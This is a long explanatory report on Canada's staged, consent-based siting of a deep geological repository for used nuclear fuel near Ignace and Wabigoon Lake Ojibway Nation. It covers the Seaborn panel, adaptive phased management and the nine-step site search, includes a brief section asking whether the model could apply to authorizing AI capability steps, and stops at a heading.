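# Canada's staged consent process for a nuclear waste repository, and whether it could model the authorization of AI capability steps

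## The waste, the site and the parties whose consent is at issue

Canada plans to bury the used fuel from its nuclear reactors in northwestern Ontario, in a deep geological repository, which is a network of tunnels and rooms hundreds of metres down in stable rock. The Nuclear Waste Management Organization (NWMO) is in charge of the project. It is a not-for-profit that the owners of the waste founded and fund under a 2002 federal law. In November 2024, after a 14-year search, the NWMO chose a site between the towns of Ignace and Dryden. The two host communities are the Township of Ignace, a municipality of about 1,200 people, and Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation, an Anishinaabe First Nation whose territory includes the site. Construction has not begun. The federal review that opened in January 2026 was still under way in early November, according to NetNewsLedger's *NWMO cites ancient groundwater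 at Revell site as regulators continue review* (2026).

### Used fuel and where it is now

A fuel bundle for a Canadian reactor is a 24-kilogram cylinder of 37 rods, as Exner-Pirot (2024) explains in a commentary for the Macdonald-Laurier Institute, a think tank. It looks the same after use but is highly radioactive. Its radioactivity falls by 60 per cent in the first hour after it leaves the reactor, and by more than 99 per cent after seven to ten years in a pool of water.

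The remainder makes a repository necessary. Caesium-137 and strontium-90, with half-lives of about 30 years, keep a bundle dangerous to stand near for centuries. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years, so about a thousandth of it remains after 240,000 years. Iodine-129 lasts for millions of years and moves easily with water. Over such periods, groundwater replaces direct exposure as the main worry, because it could corrode the packaging and carry dissolved material to wells, lakes and food.

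Canada had about 3.3 million used fuel bundles in storage at the end of June 2024, containing about 64,260 tonnes of uranium and other heavy metal (Reilly, 2024, *Nuclear Fuel Waste Projections in Canada*). The country's reactors add about 90,000 bundles a year. The whole stock is small enough to fit in about nine hockey rinks, filled to the top of the boards, according to the NWMO's *Canada's used nuclear fuel* (2024).

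The fuel comes mainly from power stations in Ontario, Quebec and New Brunswick, and it has stayed at the reactor sites. It spends its first years in a pool inside the station and then moves to dry containers, vaults or silos. Ontario Power Generation (OPG), the provincially owned utility, runs three waste facilities, at Darlington, at Pickering and in Bruce County (*Nuclear Waste Management Facility Performance Report*, 2025). The Bruce County facility has operated since 1974, and its current licence ends in 2027. Pickering's ends in 2028 and Darlington's in 2033 (OPG, 2025).

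The NWMO calls this storage safe but temporary. Someone has to guard it, inspect it and eventually replace the containers. The argument for a repository is that no society can promise to do this for as long as the fuel stays dangerous. Present storage also matters to consent, because if every community in Canada refused the repository, the fuel would stay where it is, in licensed facilities that work for now. The disadvantages of refusing would be small in any single year but would matter in the long run.

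### The repository

The site is named after the Revell Batholith, a large body of crystalline rock. The NWMO drilled six boreholes into it between 2017 and 2022, each a kilometre long, according to its *Activities in the Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation-Ignace area*. The organization argues that ancient groundwater there supports its safety case, because water that has stayed in place for a very long time suggests that little moves at that depth. NetNewsLedger adds that the sampling was limited.

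Published figures for the repository's depth differ. The NWMO's *Initial Project Description Plain Language Summary* (2025), which summarizes the organization's filing with the federal reviewers, gives a depth "greater than 500 m". World Nuclear News' *Canadian repository project moves on to review stage* gives 650 to 800 metres, and Nuclear Engineering International's *Canada advances nuclear waste plans* gives 650 to 850 metres. The World Nuclear News article also gives the underground footprint as about two kilometres by three.

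Under the current design, remotely controlled equipment at a surface plant would load used fuel into copper-coated containers and enclose each container in a box of bentonite, a clay that swells when wet. The plant would package a planned 120,000 fuel bundles a year in 2,500 containers, or 48 bundles per container. About ten containers would go underground into placement rooms each working day, and crews would seal each full room with concrete and more bentonite. The copper keeps water off the fuel. If it fails, the clay slows anything moving in or out, and anything that escapes has to travel a long way through rock to reach people living above.

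The Impact Assessment Agency of Canada's *Public notice* (2026) describes a facility that would "operate for about 160 years", with waste being placed underground for less than a third of that time. The NWMO expects to prepare the site and build from 2030 to 2042, place fuel from 2043 to 2092, and then spend about a century on monitoring, dismantling and closure. A child born in Ignace in the year of the site decision would be about 19 when the first container was placed and 68 when the last one was.

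The project has a stated capacity of 5.9 million bundles, which is the NWMO's projection of everything Canada's present reactors will produce in their lifetimes. Wawa-news' *Deep flaws noted as Federal Impact Assessment for NWMO’s Deep Geological Repository* (2026) reports that opponents in the alliance We the Nuclear Free North put the amount at 150,000 tonnes. The two figures roughly agree, since 5.9 million bundles at 24 kilograms each come to about 142,000 tonnes. The NWMO states that any larger inventory would need approval from the host communities as well as the regulators, so the communities' consent to this repository covers only the stated amount of waste.

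### Who can decide what

The NWMO is responsible for the project. It chooses the site, designs the repository and applies for approvals. Its funders are the owners of the fuel: OPG, Hydro-Québec, New Brunswick Power and Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, a federal Crown corporation. Exner-Pirot traces this arrangement to the "polluter pays" principle. The NWMO could abandon the Revell site, but it could not drop the repository on its own authority, because the federal government adopted that plan in 2007 and the Nuclear Fuel Waste Act of 2002 obliges the NWMO to carry it out.

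Ignace was the first community to put its area forward, in 2010, and for the next 14 years it could choose whether to stay in the search. It has no authority over land use at the site because the site lies "just outside our municipality", as the Township of Ignace (2026) wrote in a letter supporting the project.

Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation's reserve is 21 kilometres from the site, compared with 43 for Ignace, and the Nation's nearest resident lives 12 kilometres away. In a section it wrote for the NWMO's *Initial Project Description* (2025), the Nation recalls that Ignace's expression of interest brought it into the conversation "involuntarily". The Nation now runs its own Regulatory Assessment and Approval Process, which applies Anishinaabe law to development in its territory, and the NWMO has committed by contract to abide by the outcome.

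Other First Nations have a stake through Treaty #3, which the Crown and Anishinaabe nations made in 1873 and which covers the site and much of northwestern Ontario. Under the written English text, the nations surrendered their title in return for reserves, annual payments and continued hunting and fishing. Many Anishinaabe hold that their ancestors agreed to share the land and kept their authority over it. The NWMO names four nations besides Wabigoon Lake that the project may affect: Eagle Lake, Lac Seul, Lac des Mille Lacs and Seine River. The site search did not give them a host's power to accept or refuse the repository, but they can assert treaty and constitutional rights in the federal review and in court. The site also lies at the headwaters of the Wabigoon and Turtle-Rainy River watersheds, which opponents emphasize because it means more people could claim to be downstream.

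Federal bodies hold the statutory powers of refusal. The Impact Assessment Agency organizes the review of the project's effects on the environment, health, society and Indigenous rights, but its role is advisory. The federal cabinet then makes the political decision whether the public interest justifies any serious harm the review has found. The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC), the nuclear regulator, works with the Agency on a joint review and also decides on successive licences for preparing the site, building, operating and decommissioning. It can refuse any of them on safety grounds. Ontario issues its own permits, and the NWMO needed provincial permission even for the boreholes.

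### Four things people call consent

People arguing about the repository use "consent" for at least four different things, and a refusal does something different in each case.

A township's residents vote on whether they are willing to host the repository. In Ignace, the council then gave the formal answer in July 2024. No statute gives the vote legal force. The Nuclear Fuel Waste Act does not make a host's agreement a condition of building, and a township cannot veto a project that falls under federal nuclear law. The NWMO promised in 2010 to build the repository only where it found informed and willing hosts, and that promise would have given a refusal from Ignace its effect. The hosting agreement of March 2024 added a contract that binds only the township and the NWMO.

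Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation acts as a government with jurisdiction over its territory, and under Anishinaabe law its refusal would be a ruling on the project. In Canadian law, the clearest support for a refusal is the Nation's contract with the NWMO. The contract is confidential, so outsiders cannot tell what remedy the Nation would have if the NWMO broke it, and a contract with the NWMO does not by itself bind the cabinet or the CNSC. Official descriptions of the consent also vary. Natural Resources Canada's *Statement from the Minister of Energy and Natural Resources on Site Decision* (2024) refers to votes in favour of "pursuing next steps", and NWMO (2026) describes both hosts as "potential host communities" that agreed to enter the regulatory phase. The NWMO's project summary describes a broader but still conditional consent, in which the Nation has agreed to host for the project's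 full duration, subject to approvals that include the Nation's own.

The duty to consult falls on the Crown, meaning the federal and provincial governments. Section 35 of the Constitution Act, 1982 protects Aboriginal and treaty rights. Before a government makes a decision that may harm those rights, it must consult the people who hold them and, where appropriate, accommodate their concerns, for instance by changing the plan or attaching conditions. The Crown can delegate part of this work but keeps the legal responsibility. Ontario delegated consultation on the borehole drilling to the NWMO, and a 2009 memorandum sets out how the NWMO and the federal natural resources department divide their roles. Strictly speaking, nobody gives consent in this process, and a nation's objection does not stop the project. If the consultation was inadequate, however, the nation can ask a court to set the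 approval aside, and the government may then have to consult again before making a new decision.

Free, prior and informed consent is the standard in the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which the General Assembly adopted in 2007. Indigenous peoples give this consent through institutions of their own choosing, without coercion, before the decision and with adequate information about the proposal. The Declaration calls on states to consult Indigenous peoples in order to obtain their consent before approving projects on their lands. It also calls on states to ensure that no one stores or disposes of hazardous materials there without it. A federal act of 2021 commits Canada to bring its laws into line with the Declaration. Canadian courts have not settled whether a refusal under this standard can block a federal approval.

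The NWMO has taken on part of the standard voluntarily. In its filing, it pledges to "seek" the free, prior and informed consent of the affected people of Wabigoon Lake before proceeding with development. That pledge doesn't settle what happens if they refuse, although the separate commitment to the Nation's approval process appears firmer. The pledge also covers only one nation. *Ontario's proposed nuclear waste repository must obtain consent* (Speak, Sinclair and Bernauer, 2026) argues that all the affected First Nations have to agree, and reports that nations near the site say no one consulted them.

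### The question about AI

Developers of artificial intelligence also proceed by steps, each new system able to do more than the one before, and the people whom a step exposes to risk mostly have no part in the decision to take it. A scheme modeled on Canada's could require public authorization for each large increase in capability, from someone with a real power to refuse. In Canada, the communities that the NWMO asked could refuse mainly because the NWMO had promised or contracted to respect their answer, while the cabinet and the CNSC hold the statutory power to refuse. An AI scheme would have to specify who could refuse, and whether that power came from statute or from a promise or contract. It would also need a stated point beyond which an earlier yes no longer holds, like Canada's ceiling of 5.9 million bundles of used fuel, but abilities are far harder to count than bundles. Canada's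 used fuel already exists and can stay in storage while people decide, whereas an AI developer that waits for permission may see a competitor build the system first.

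## From a rejected proposal to adaptive phased management, 1978 to 2007

The NWMO's plan is Canada's second attempt at a repository for used fuel. The first came from Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), the federal company that developed the country's reactors. It ended in 1998, when an independent panel advised governments not to adopt AECL's proposal, mainly because AECL had not shown that the public supported it. Parliament then required the owners of the waste to set up a new organization, the NWMO, and start again by comparing options. Several rules of the later site search, including a community's right to withdraw, closely resemble the panel's recommendations.

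### A concept without a site

In 1977 a group of experts led by Kenneth Hare reviewed options for managing nuclear waste for the federal energy department. They considered surface storage, reprocessing, and disposal in ice sheets, under the sea floor and in space, and concluded that burial in rock had the best prospects. Their first choice was the crystalline rock of the Canadian Shield, which underlies much of central and northern Canada. They wanted the first repository in Ontario because that province would produce most of the waste. The federal and Ontario governments accepted the idea in 1978 and gave AECL the job of verifying it. According to the Canadian Environmental Assessment Agency's *Panel Report* (1998), the tentative schedule was that a site would be chosen in 1983 and a full-scale facility would be running by 2000.

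Ontario also had a reason to hurry. In 1978, a provincial royal commission on electricity under Arthur Porter proposed that an independent committee judge progress on waste. The commission thought a moratorium on additional nuclear plants would be justified if the committee was dissatisfied by 1985. The Canadian Coalition for Nuclear Responsibility, a campaign group, reprinted these conclusions in *Findings HLW*.

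In 1981 the two governments agreed that nobody would look for a site until a full federal hearing had taken place and both had approved the concept. Either could therefore stop the project before it reached any particular town. The towns had nothing to refuse because nobody knew which of them AECL's design might affect.

AECL developed a general design in which containers built to last at least 500 years would hold the used fuel 500 to 1,000 metres down in the rock of the Shield. Crews would eventually seal every tunnel and shaft, after which safety would not depend on anyone maintaining the site. The reference facility had room for 10 million fuel bundles, although the reactors of the time would produce only about 3.6 million by 2033. AECL expected a facility of that size to cost $13.3 billion in 1991 dollars, and one with half the capacity to cost $8.7 billion. The research cost $575 million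 between 1978 and early 1996.

The safety case rested on computer models. Each run drew a random value for every uncertain input and calculated the radiation dose that people near the site might receive. For a site with good rock, AECL made about 40,000 runs covering the first 10,000 years. The average dose was more than five million times below the regulator's limit, and the worst single run was about 1,350 times below it. AECL then modelled a poorer site, with more permeable rock and copper containers instead of titanium ones. The margin there shrank to a factor of about 25.

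Fifteen independent scientists reviewed this work for the panel. They called the modelling unreliable and thought it could not settle whether the concept was safe. They still believed the concept could work, given good containers, old saline groundwater and rock with few fractures, and they recommended starting the search for a site. The staff of the nuclear regulator, then called the Atomic Energy Control Board, thought that AECL's submission did not prove the case by itself, but that studies elsewhere gave enough confidence to go on to siting. The reasoning, which is familiar in engineering, was that only a real site could supply the missing data. Going ahead also meant asking people to accept the next step based on evidence that the reviewers had just criticized.

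### How the Seaborn panel judged the concept

The federal environment minister appointed the panel in 1989, with Blair Seaborn, a former diplomat and deputy minister, as its chair. In 1991 the minister added an eighth member, from the Aboriginal community. The panel held hearings in 16 communities from March 1996 to March 1997, and 531 people registered to speak. Southam News' *Geologic Disposal Not Acceptable to Public* (1998) put the cost of the whole review at $7 million.

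The panel found the safety of AECL's concept "on balance adequately demonstrated for a conceptual stage of development" from a technical perspective, but found that AECL had not demonstrated safety from a social perspective.

People who took what the panel called a social perspective gave more weight to how bad and how lasting an accident could be than to how unlikely it was. They doubted that a model could predict events thousands of years ahead, and they trusted people to watch over the waste more than they trusted a sealed vault. In *Insights from the Panel Review Process*, a talk to the Canadian Nuclear Society, Seaborn (1998) observed that the two camps also interpreted the scientists' criticisms differently. The technically minded took them as ordinary peer review and saw no conflict with moving on to siting. Others concluded that the concept was fatally flawed if reputable scientists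 had found serious shortcomings in it.

Not all the panel's members fully agreed with either assessment, and the report said so beside each. Seaborn acknowledged that the members differed most clearly over the meaning of safety. Using two perspectives may therefore have been partly a way for a divided panel to sign a single report. But all eight members agreed that a concept had to satisfy both perspectives.

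Safety was only one of the panel's six conditions for an acceptable concept. The others were broad public support, a sound ethical and social framework, the support of Aboriginal people, a comparison with other options, and an organization and a regulator that people could trust. The panel found that AECL's concept fell short on all six.

The panel wrote that the concept "has not been demonstrated to have broad public support", a weaker claim than saying that most Canadians opposed it. It had no survey data that could settle the question, and it admitted that the people at its hearings might not represent the public. One speaker had counted 144 presentations since January 1997 that rejected the proposal or expressed serious doubts. A provincial branch of the Risk Assessment Society replied, in effect, that hearings attract people from the extremes. The panel put the burden of proof on AECL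 and added that enough people opposed the proposal to make going ahead unwise.

The evidence of Indigenous opposition was firmer. Aboriginal associations and band councils had passed 20 resolutions against disposal and transport in treaty areas that covered nearly all of central and northern Ontario, and in areas elsewhere. Brian Davey, deputy grand chief of Nishnawbe Aski Nation, testified that neither AECL nor the provincial utility, Ontario Hydro, had offered his people the time or the resources to hold their own consultation. The resolutions could not legally block the concept, but they influenced the outcome because the panel had made Aboriginal support a condition of acceptability.

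AECL's failure to offer alternatives also counted against it, although this was only partly its own doing. Governments had told it to study only burial in rock. In its 1992 guidelines, the panel then asked AECL to discuss other options in enough detail for a meaningful comparison, but AECL supplied little. "A choice of one is not a choice," the panel wrote. New Brunswick Power, one of the waste's owners, told the panel that dry storage above ground was cheap, simple and accepted by the public, and that it did not find the ethical arguments for deep disposal convincing.

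Seaborn also reported that some people at hearings around the country suspected governments of wanting approval in principle so that they could treat the waste problem as solved and later brush aside any community that objected. Asking for consent to a concept does carry this risk. People in most places can agree to burial "somewhere in the Shield" without being affected themselves, and the town that eventually gets the proposal then has to argue against a national decision. Voice of Women, a peace group, argued that each milestone passed and each sum spent would make it less likely that anyone would abandon the project. A right to refuse at every stage is worth less if refusing becomes more expensive for everyone else as the project advances.

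### What the panel asked for instead

The panel advised governments not to look for a site until the public had broadly accepted a way of managing the waste. It proposed spending about a year setting up new institutions and about two years comparing options and choosing one before the search began. Accepting a concept would not mean accepting a project, so the public, especially the potential host and its neighbours, would have to be asked again once there was a specific site and design. Seaborn expected the search for a suitable region and a willing host to take about another 20 years. The site decision came 26 years after the panel reported.

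The panel set out rules for potential hosts that anticipated much of what the NWMO later adopted. A community could invite an investigation without committing to anything, and it could leave at any time before it signed a final binding agreement. It would decide early how to make its final decision, and the panel warned that a simple majority would not necessarily show acceptance. The organization in charge would pay for independent advisers. John Murphy was mayor of Deep River, Ontario, which had volunteered in an earlier search for a low-level waste site. He told the panel that the town had been able to stay in the process by choice until the end because it could withdraw whenever it liked.

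Indigenous peoples would design and run their own participation process, with adequate funding. The panel wanted the federal government to start it immediately, before anyone developed the options. It also wanted negotiated deadlines, so that the process could not hold up other participants indefinitely.

The panel's main institutional proposal was a new agency at arm's length from AECL and the utilities. The waste's producers and owners would pay for it through a segregated fund, but the federal government would appoint its board, its president and an advisory council of about 12 to 20 people. The auditor general would examine its work, and the federal access-to-information law would apply to it. The panel allowed that the utilities might form the agency as a not-for-profit corporation, but it did not want the people in charge to answer to companies with an interest in a quick or cheap solution.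 Participants had complained that AECL and Ontario Hydro wanted the waste problem solved so that they could keep selling or running reactors.

### What the government took up, and the Act of 2002

The government replied in December 1998. Natural Resources Canada's *Goodale Announces Government Response to Panel on Nuclear Fuel Waste* (1998) stressed that the producers and owners of the waste would be responsible for managing it properly in the long term. The Nuclear Fuel Waste Act, which came into force on 15 November 2002, made that policy law.

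The Act required the companies that produced nuclear power (OPG, Hydro-Québec and New Brunswick Power) to create a waste management organization, which became the NWMO. The companies would pay for it, as the panel had recommended, but they would also control it, which the panel had not recommended. They chose the board and drew its first directors from their own ranks, and the board appointed the advisory council. The federal access-to-information law did not cover the new organization. The Act required the NWMO to consult the general public, "and in particular aboriginal peoples", on each approach it studied, but did not establish a participation process designed by Indigenous peoples.

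This arrangement fit federal policy, which since 1996 had made waste producers responsible for organizing and operating disposal as well as paying for it. A government-run agency could have blurred who was liable if costs rose, and the panel had listed clear liability among the advantages of a corporation formed by the utilities. But the arrangement weakened trust, because the organization that would ask towns and First Nations to believe its account of the risks belonged to the companies that needed somewhere to put the waste.

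The Act was stricter about money. Each owner had to open a trust fund within days and make a first deposit: $500 million from OPG, $20 million each from Hydro-Québec and New Brunswick Power, and $10 million from AECL. Annual payments followed. The funds addressed a concern of the panel, which had seen no proof that the utilities were setting enough aside.

The NWMO had three years, until 15 November 2005, to study the options and recommend one. It had to cover at least three:

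- deep disposal in the Canadian Shield, based on AECL's concept and taking account of the panel's views;
- storage at the reactor sites;
- storage at one central facility, above or below ground.

For each approach, the study had to describe the technology, name a region where it might go, set out a timetable, and compare the benefits, risks and costs, including ethical and social ones. The federal cabinet would then choose from these approaches. Provinces, Indigenous peoples and communities had no vote. Anyone who opposed a repository could at most argue for leaving the fuel at the reactors.

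### The study of 2002 to 2005

The NWMO conducted its study in public, over several rounds. In 2003 it published a discussion paper on which questions to ask, in 2004 a second paper comparing the options, and in spring 2005 a draft recommendation. It sent the final version, *Choosing a Way Forward*, to the minister that November. In between, it held meetings in every province and territory and paid national Indigenous organizations to run their own dialogues. A think tank, Canadian Policy Research Networks, brought together 462 people chosen to reflect the population for day-long discussions in 12 cities. By the NWMO's count, about 18,000 people took part in the study in some way.

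To compare the options, the NWMO appointed a team of specialists from several fields. From the public discussions and its own work, the team settled on eight objectives: fairness, public health and safety, worker health and safety, community well-being, security, environmental integrity, economic viability and adaptability. The last of these meant the ability to change course as knowledge or circumstances changed. The team then used a technique called multi-attribute analysis, which breaks a hard choice into smaller judgments. Analysts score each option on each objective, and anyone who wants an overall ranking gives each objective a weight and adds up the results:

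overall value of an option = (weight 1 × score 1) + (weight 2 × score 2) + … + (weight 8 × score 8)

Experts can do much of the scoring, but the weights express what people care about, and no expert can supply the correct ones. Someone who cares most about controlling the waste over the next century will tend to favour storage, while someone who worries about what happens after governments collapse will tend to favour burial. The method shows where this disagreement lies but doesn't remove it.

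The period considered affected the comparison as much as the weights did. The team looked separately at roughly the next 175 years and at everything after that. Storage did well in the first period because the technology already existed, the fuel was easy to inspect and move, and storage at the reactors would avoid transporting it. It did much worse over the longer period because it relied on every future generation to guard and rebuild the sites. Deep disposal did better in that period on almost every objective. It was weak on adaptability because AECL designed the vault to be sealed and never need another visit.

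The three approaches therefore failed at different times, and the NWMO proposed a fourth, adaptive phased management, that combined them in sequence. The Act allowed this because it required each of the three methods to be the sole basis of at least one approach but did not limit the study to those. Under the proposal, Canada would work toward placing the fuel in a deep repository over several decades, with storage in the meantime and a chance to reconsider at each stage.

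The Seaborn panel had already asked for flexibility and a step-by-step approach, and *Disposition of High-Level Waste and Spent Nuclear Fuel* (2001), a report by the US National Research Council, had recommended a stepwise process within an adaptive management system. The NWMO turned these ideas into a plan that a cabinet could adopt. It estimated that the plan would cost about $24 billion in 2002 dollars, well above its figure for deep disposal alone, partly because the estimate included an extra storage facility.

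### Three phases and the choices between them

The study gave the phases approximate lengths and no fixed dates.

| Phase | Approximate period | Main work | Choices left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | First 30 years | Keep the fuel at the reactors, find a site with a willing host, build an underground laboratory there | Whether to build a shallow underground store at the site |
| Central storage and demonstration | Next 30 years | Test the repository technology, and move fuel to the shallow store if there is one | Whether the technology is ready, and when to build the repository |
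| Containment and monitoring | After about 60 years | Place the fuel in the repository and monitor it | Whether to take fuel back out, and when to close the repository |

The optional shallow store would have let the reactor sites send away their fuel before the repository was ready, and it would have protected against delay in the later stages. But it would also have moved the waste into the host's territory decades before anyone had finished testing the permanent solution, so a community that had agreed to a repository might have ended up with an indefinite storage site. The NWMO's present project omits the shallow store, which largely explains why it expects to place the first fuel in 2043, about 36 years after the cabinet's decision rather than 60.

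Retrievability means that people can still get the fuel out after placing it. The NWMO promised to keep that possible until a future society decided to close the repository. This addressed an objection many people had raised at the Seaborn hearings, that sealing the vault would take the decision away from later generations. But retrieval gets harder with time. Once crews have filled a room and sealed it with clay and concrete, retrieval becomes a mining operation with highly radioactive material. It would be feasible but slow and costly, and the fuel would need somewhere to go afterwards.

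### Adapting the plan and refusing it

The NWMO, the regulators and governments make the choices in the table, which are mostly about timing and technique. The NWMO promised to involve the public in these choices, but nothing in the Act entitles a host to order a pause or a retrieval. The word "adaptive" can therefore wrongly suggest that affected communities control the plan at every stage.

A community's power to refuse came from a separate commitment in the study to seek a willing host. When a community left the nine-step site search that followed, the plan continued and the NWMO kept looking elsewhere.

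The two ideas can also conflict. Adaptability depends on leaving later decisions open, but a host needs to know fairly precisely what it is agreeing to. If the NWMO changes the design, the schedule or the kind of fuel after the host has agreed, the change may fall within the flexibility the plan promised, or it may result in something the host never accepted. *Choosing a Way Forward* did not settle which changes would require the host's consent again, leaving that to the hosting agreements.

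### The critics and the NWMO's reply

The sharpest criticism of the consultation concerned the questions it left out. In *Deliberative Democracy for the Future* (2008), the political scientist Genevieve Fuji Johnson judged it by the standards of deliberative democracy, the theory that a decision is legitimate when the people it affects can take part as equals, challenge its premises and hear reasons they could accept. She credited the NWMO with a more open process than AECL's, but argued that the industry kept control of the agenda and the final recommendation. Participants could discuss at length how to manage the waste, but the NWMO's mandate did not cover whether Canada should keep producing it.

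Darrin Durant, a scholar of science and technology policy, was harsher in *Burying Globally, Acting Locally: Control and Co-option in Nuclear Waste Management* (2007). In his account, the emphasis on dialogue and shared values drew critics into helping to solve the industry's problem, while the industry's future was not open for discussion. An agreed solution for the waste would also remove one of the main objections to new reactors, so critics who took part might strengthen an industry they opposed.

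Indigenous organizations had a different complaint. The Assembly of First Nations, which represents First Nations chiefs across the country, ran one of the dialogues the NWMO funded, but maintained that these discussions were not the consultation the Crown owed to rights holders. The funding was an improvement on the AECL period, when Davey had complained of receiving none. But the Act's three-year limit also applied to Indigenous participants, and Parliament had already chosen the options under study, although the panel had wanted these participants to help develop them.

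On energy policy, the NWMO replied that it had no mandate to decide the future of nuclear power and that its study aimed neither to promote nor to penalize nuclear power. It said that question belonged to governments and deserved its own public process. The used fuel already existed and would need the same care even if every reactor closed the next day. The NWMO added that a large expansion of nuclear power would change the study's assumptions and require a new review.

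This is a fairly convincing defence of the NWMO, because the limit was older than the organization. The Seaborn panel's terms of reference had also excluded energy policy, and people at the hearings had resented it. Seaborn noted that the federal government had promised a parallel review of electricity generation, including nuclear power, and had not followed through. The defence is weaker as an answer to the public, because each body could truthfully reply that the question lay outside its mandate, and no other body took it up. The Porter commission had once suggested making new reactors depend on progress with waste, but the 2002 Act contained no such link.

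Events soon gave the critics some support. In June 2006, while the NWMO's recommendation was still before the cabinet, Ontario's energy minister directed the province's planners to maintain nuclear capacity through refurbishment and new reactors. The federal government accepted adaptive phased management on 14 June 2007. Since AECL's time, the expected amount of waste has grown from 3.6 million bundles to 5.9 million. The Revell hosts can refuse to take more than that, but their agreement gives them no say over how much waste the reactors produce.

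## The nine steps of the site search, and how 22 communities became two, 2010 to 2020

The 2007 plan promised a willing host but didn't explain how to find one. The NWMO spent two years consulting people on that question and published its rules in May 2010. By the autumn of 2012, 22 communities in Ontario and Saskatchewan had come forward. By early 2020 only two remained, Ignace and the Municipality of South Bruce in southwestern Ontario. The NWMO had removed 19 of the other 20, and the Township of Nipigon, on Lake Superior, had withdrawn.

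### The nine steps

The NWMO's *Moving Forward Together* (2010) divides the search into nine steps. Until it signed a hosting agreement, a community advanced to the next step only if its leaders chose to and the NWMO's studies supported it.

In step 1, the NWMO briefed governments and Indigenous organizations and advertised the search, mainly in the provinces that use nuclear power. No community had joined yet, so none could withdraw at this step.

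In Step 2, a municipality or an Indigenous government could ask for a briefing and an initial screening. The request had to come from "accountable authorities", usually the elected council, and did not require a vote of residents. The NWMO then took two or three months to check readily available information against five criteria. The area needed enough land, and that land had to lie outside parks, heritage sites and other protected areas. It could not contain usable groundwater at repository depth, minerals worth mining, or any known geological feature that would make a repository unsafe. A community that failed any one criterion was excluded. One that passed could ask the NWMO for money to hire its own experts, draw up a long-term plan for the town and inform residents, and a council that stopped at this point lost little besides that funding.

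Step 3 was a preliminary assessment of whether the area was likely to have suitable rock and how the project would affect the town. The NWMO expected it to take one or two years, mostly of desk work. A council had to request the assessment, but the request committed it to nothing further. Funding now covered a local project office and work to find out what the neighbours thought, and nearby municipalities and First Nations could apply for funding too. The NWMO and the communities formed a group of outside specialists to review the findings. In practice, the NWMO split the step into a desk phase and a field phase, which included airborne surveys and geological mapping, and the step took far longer than planned.

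Step 4 was a detailed evaluation lasting about five years, with deep boreholes, laboratory tests and a study of effects on the wider region. Councils had to declare a formal interest, and the NWMO then chose which communities to study. It planned to open a "centre of expertise" in or near each one, with working scientists and public displays. It expected this stage to employ dozens of people and cost tens of millions of dollars a year. A community that left would therefore have given up existing jobs and spending, as well as those a repository might bring later. Towns along the transport routes could also get money for independent advice, but only as a group and only to help them raise questions.

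Step 5 was the community's decision. A council's word was no longer enough, because the NWMO also required a "compelling demonstration of willingness" from residents. It suggested town hall meetings, telephone polls, online surveys or a referendum, but left the choice of method to the community and set no minimum level of support. A willing community would also propose its terms, including how to settle disputes and who would pay for technical advice. A community that was unwilling, or could not show its willingness convincingly, would leave the search after eight years or more of being studied.

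In Step 6, the NWMO would choose its preferred site, so a community could say yes in Step 5 and still not be chosen. The NWMO would sign a formal agreement with the host that set the amount of used fuel. People nominated by the affected local governments and Indigenous organizations would join the NWMO's advisory council. Ignace later departed from the planned order by signing its hosting agreement four months before it announced its willingness decision.

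The remaining steps fall mostly to the regulators and the NWMO. The project has now reached step 7, the federal review and first licences, according to the NWMO's *Siting process*. Step 8 is an underground demonstration facility, to confirm what the rock is like before the NWMO applies for an operating licence. Step 9 is the repository. The NWMO allowed at least five years for approvals and at least ten for construction. It also promised that crews would seal the access tunnels and shafts only when the community, the NWMO and the regulators all agreed.

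### When the right to withdraw ended

The NWMO stated that a community could end its involvement at any time before it signed the final agreement, and added a clause that made the agreement conditional on regulatory approval. Elsewhere in the same document, it stated that the signing would come immediately before the regulatory review began, so a community could not withdraw during the review. The clause about approval means only that the project stops if the regulators refuse it.

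The right to leave therefore ended between Steps 6 and 7. A host had to commit before federal reviewers examined the project and before anyone dug the demonstration facility. If those later steps revealed a troubling problem that the regulators were willing to accept, the 2010 rules gave the host no right to withdraw, although it could try to negotiate one into its agreement. The Seaborn panel had recommended the same cut-off in 1998.

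The practical argument for the cut-off is that a federal review is expensive and specific to one site, so neither the NWMO nor the regulators would want to start one for a host that might leave halfway through. But the review is also the first time that a body with the power to refuse the project on safety grounds tests the whole case in public. Until then, a community has to rely on the NWMO's studies, the outside reviewers and whatever advice it has bought for itself.

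The rule was also only a promise that the NWMO had written itself, and no statute would have reversed a breach. The NWMO's own advisory council reviewed whether the organization followed the rule. The council's reports go to the federal government every three years and the NWMO publishes them, so anyone could have seen a breach.

Councils that left early also risked being unable to return, which the rules did not spell out. The NWMO (2012) stopped accepting new communities on 30 September 2012, after giving six months' notice, but kept the option of reopening the search if the existing candidates proved unsuitable. After that date, a council that was unsure had good reason to stay, since it could still leave the following year.

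### Ignace and Wawa enter the search

Ignace's council asked for an initial screening in August 2010, three months after the search opened. The screening ended in March 2011 and found no obvious obstacle, according to the NWMO. In November 2011 the council requested a preliminary assessment. It had also set up a liaison committee of local residents that year to help people learn about the plan. A later working group of municipal officials and NWMO staff discussed what a partnership might involve but had no decision-making power.

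The land that the NWMO studied lay outside the township of Ignace. The 2010 rules allowed this by letting a municipality work with the province to explore whether surrounding Crown land was suitable. The same rules described the host as "the local geographic community in which the facility is to be located", and Ignace does not fit that description well. A small town could therefore start the process for land where it had no authority and where First Nations had treaty rights.

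Wawa, a town near the eastern shore of Lake Superior, joined the search on 3 May 2011, when it expressed interest, according to *Initial Screening for Siting a Deep Geological Repository* (West, 2011). NWMO staff spoke to a special session of the council on 19 July. Nine days later, Northwatch, an environmental coalition from North Bay that opposed the search, held a two-hour workshop at the Wawa Motor Inn, with a presentation followed by a roundtable on what residents wanted to know. Northwatch had already held sessions in Ignace and four other northern towns. *Nuclear Waste Workshop Offered Wawa an Alternative to Industry Information* (Algoma News, 2026) recounts the episode from the paper's coverage at the time. Northwatch's spokesperson, Brennain Lloyd, argued that the towns would soon have to decide whether to go further and needed information from more than one source. Residents at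 the 2011 sessions asked about road accidents, radiation, and waste that would stay dangerous for longer than anyone could guarantee a container.

The workshops were not neutral, but they brought in critics, which the NWMO's funding for independent advice did not guarantee. A council had to request that funding and agree on its terms with the NWMO in a memorandum of understanding, so a council keen on the project could choose not to look for critics. Northwatch came without the council's invitation or the NWMO's money. It is unknown how many people attended or whether anyone changed their mind. Wawa stayed in the search for another two years, until the NWMO dropped it.

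### Who ended each candidacy

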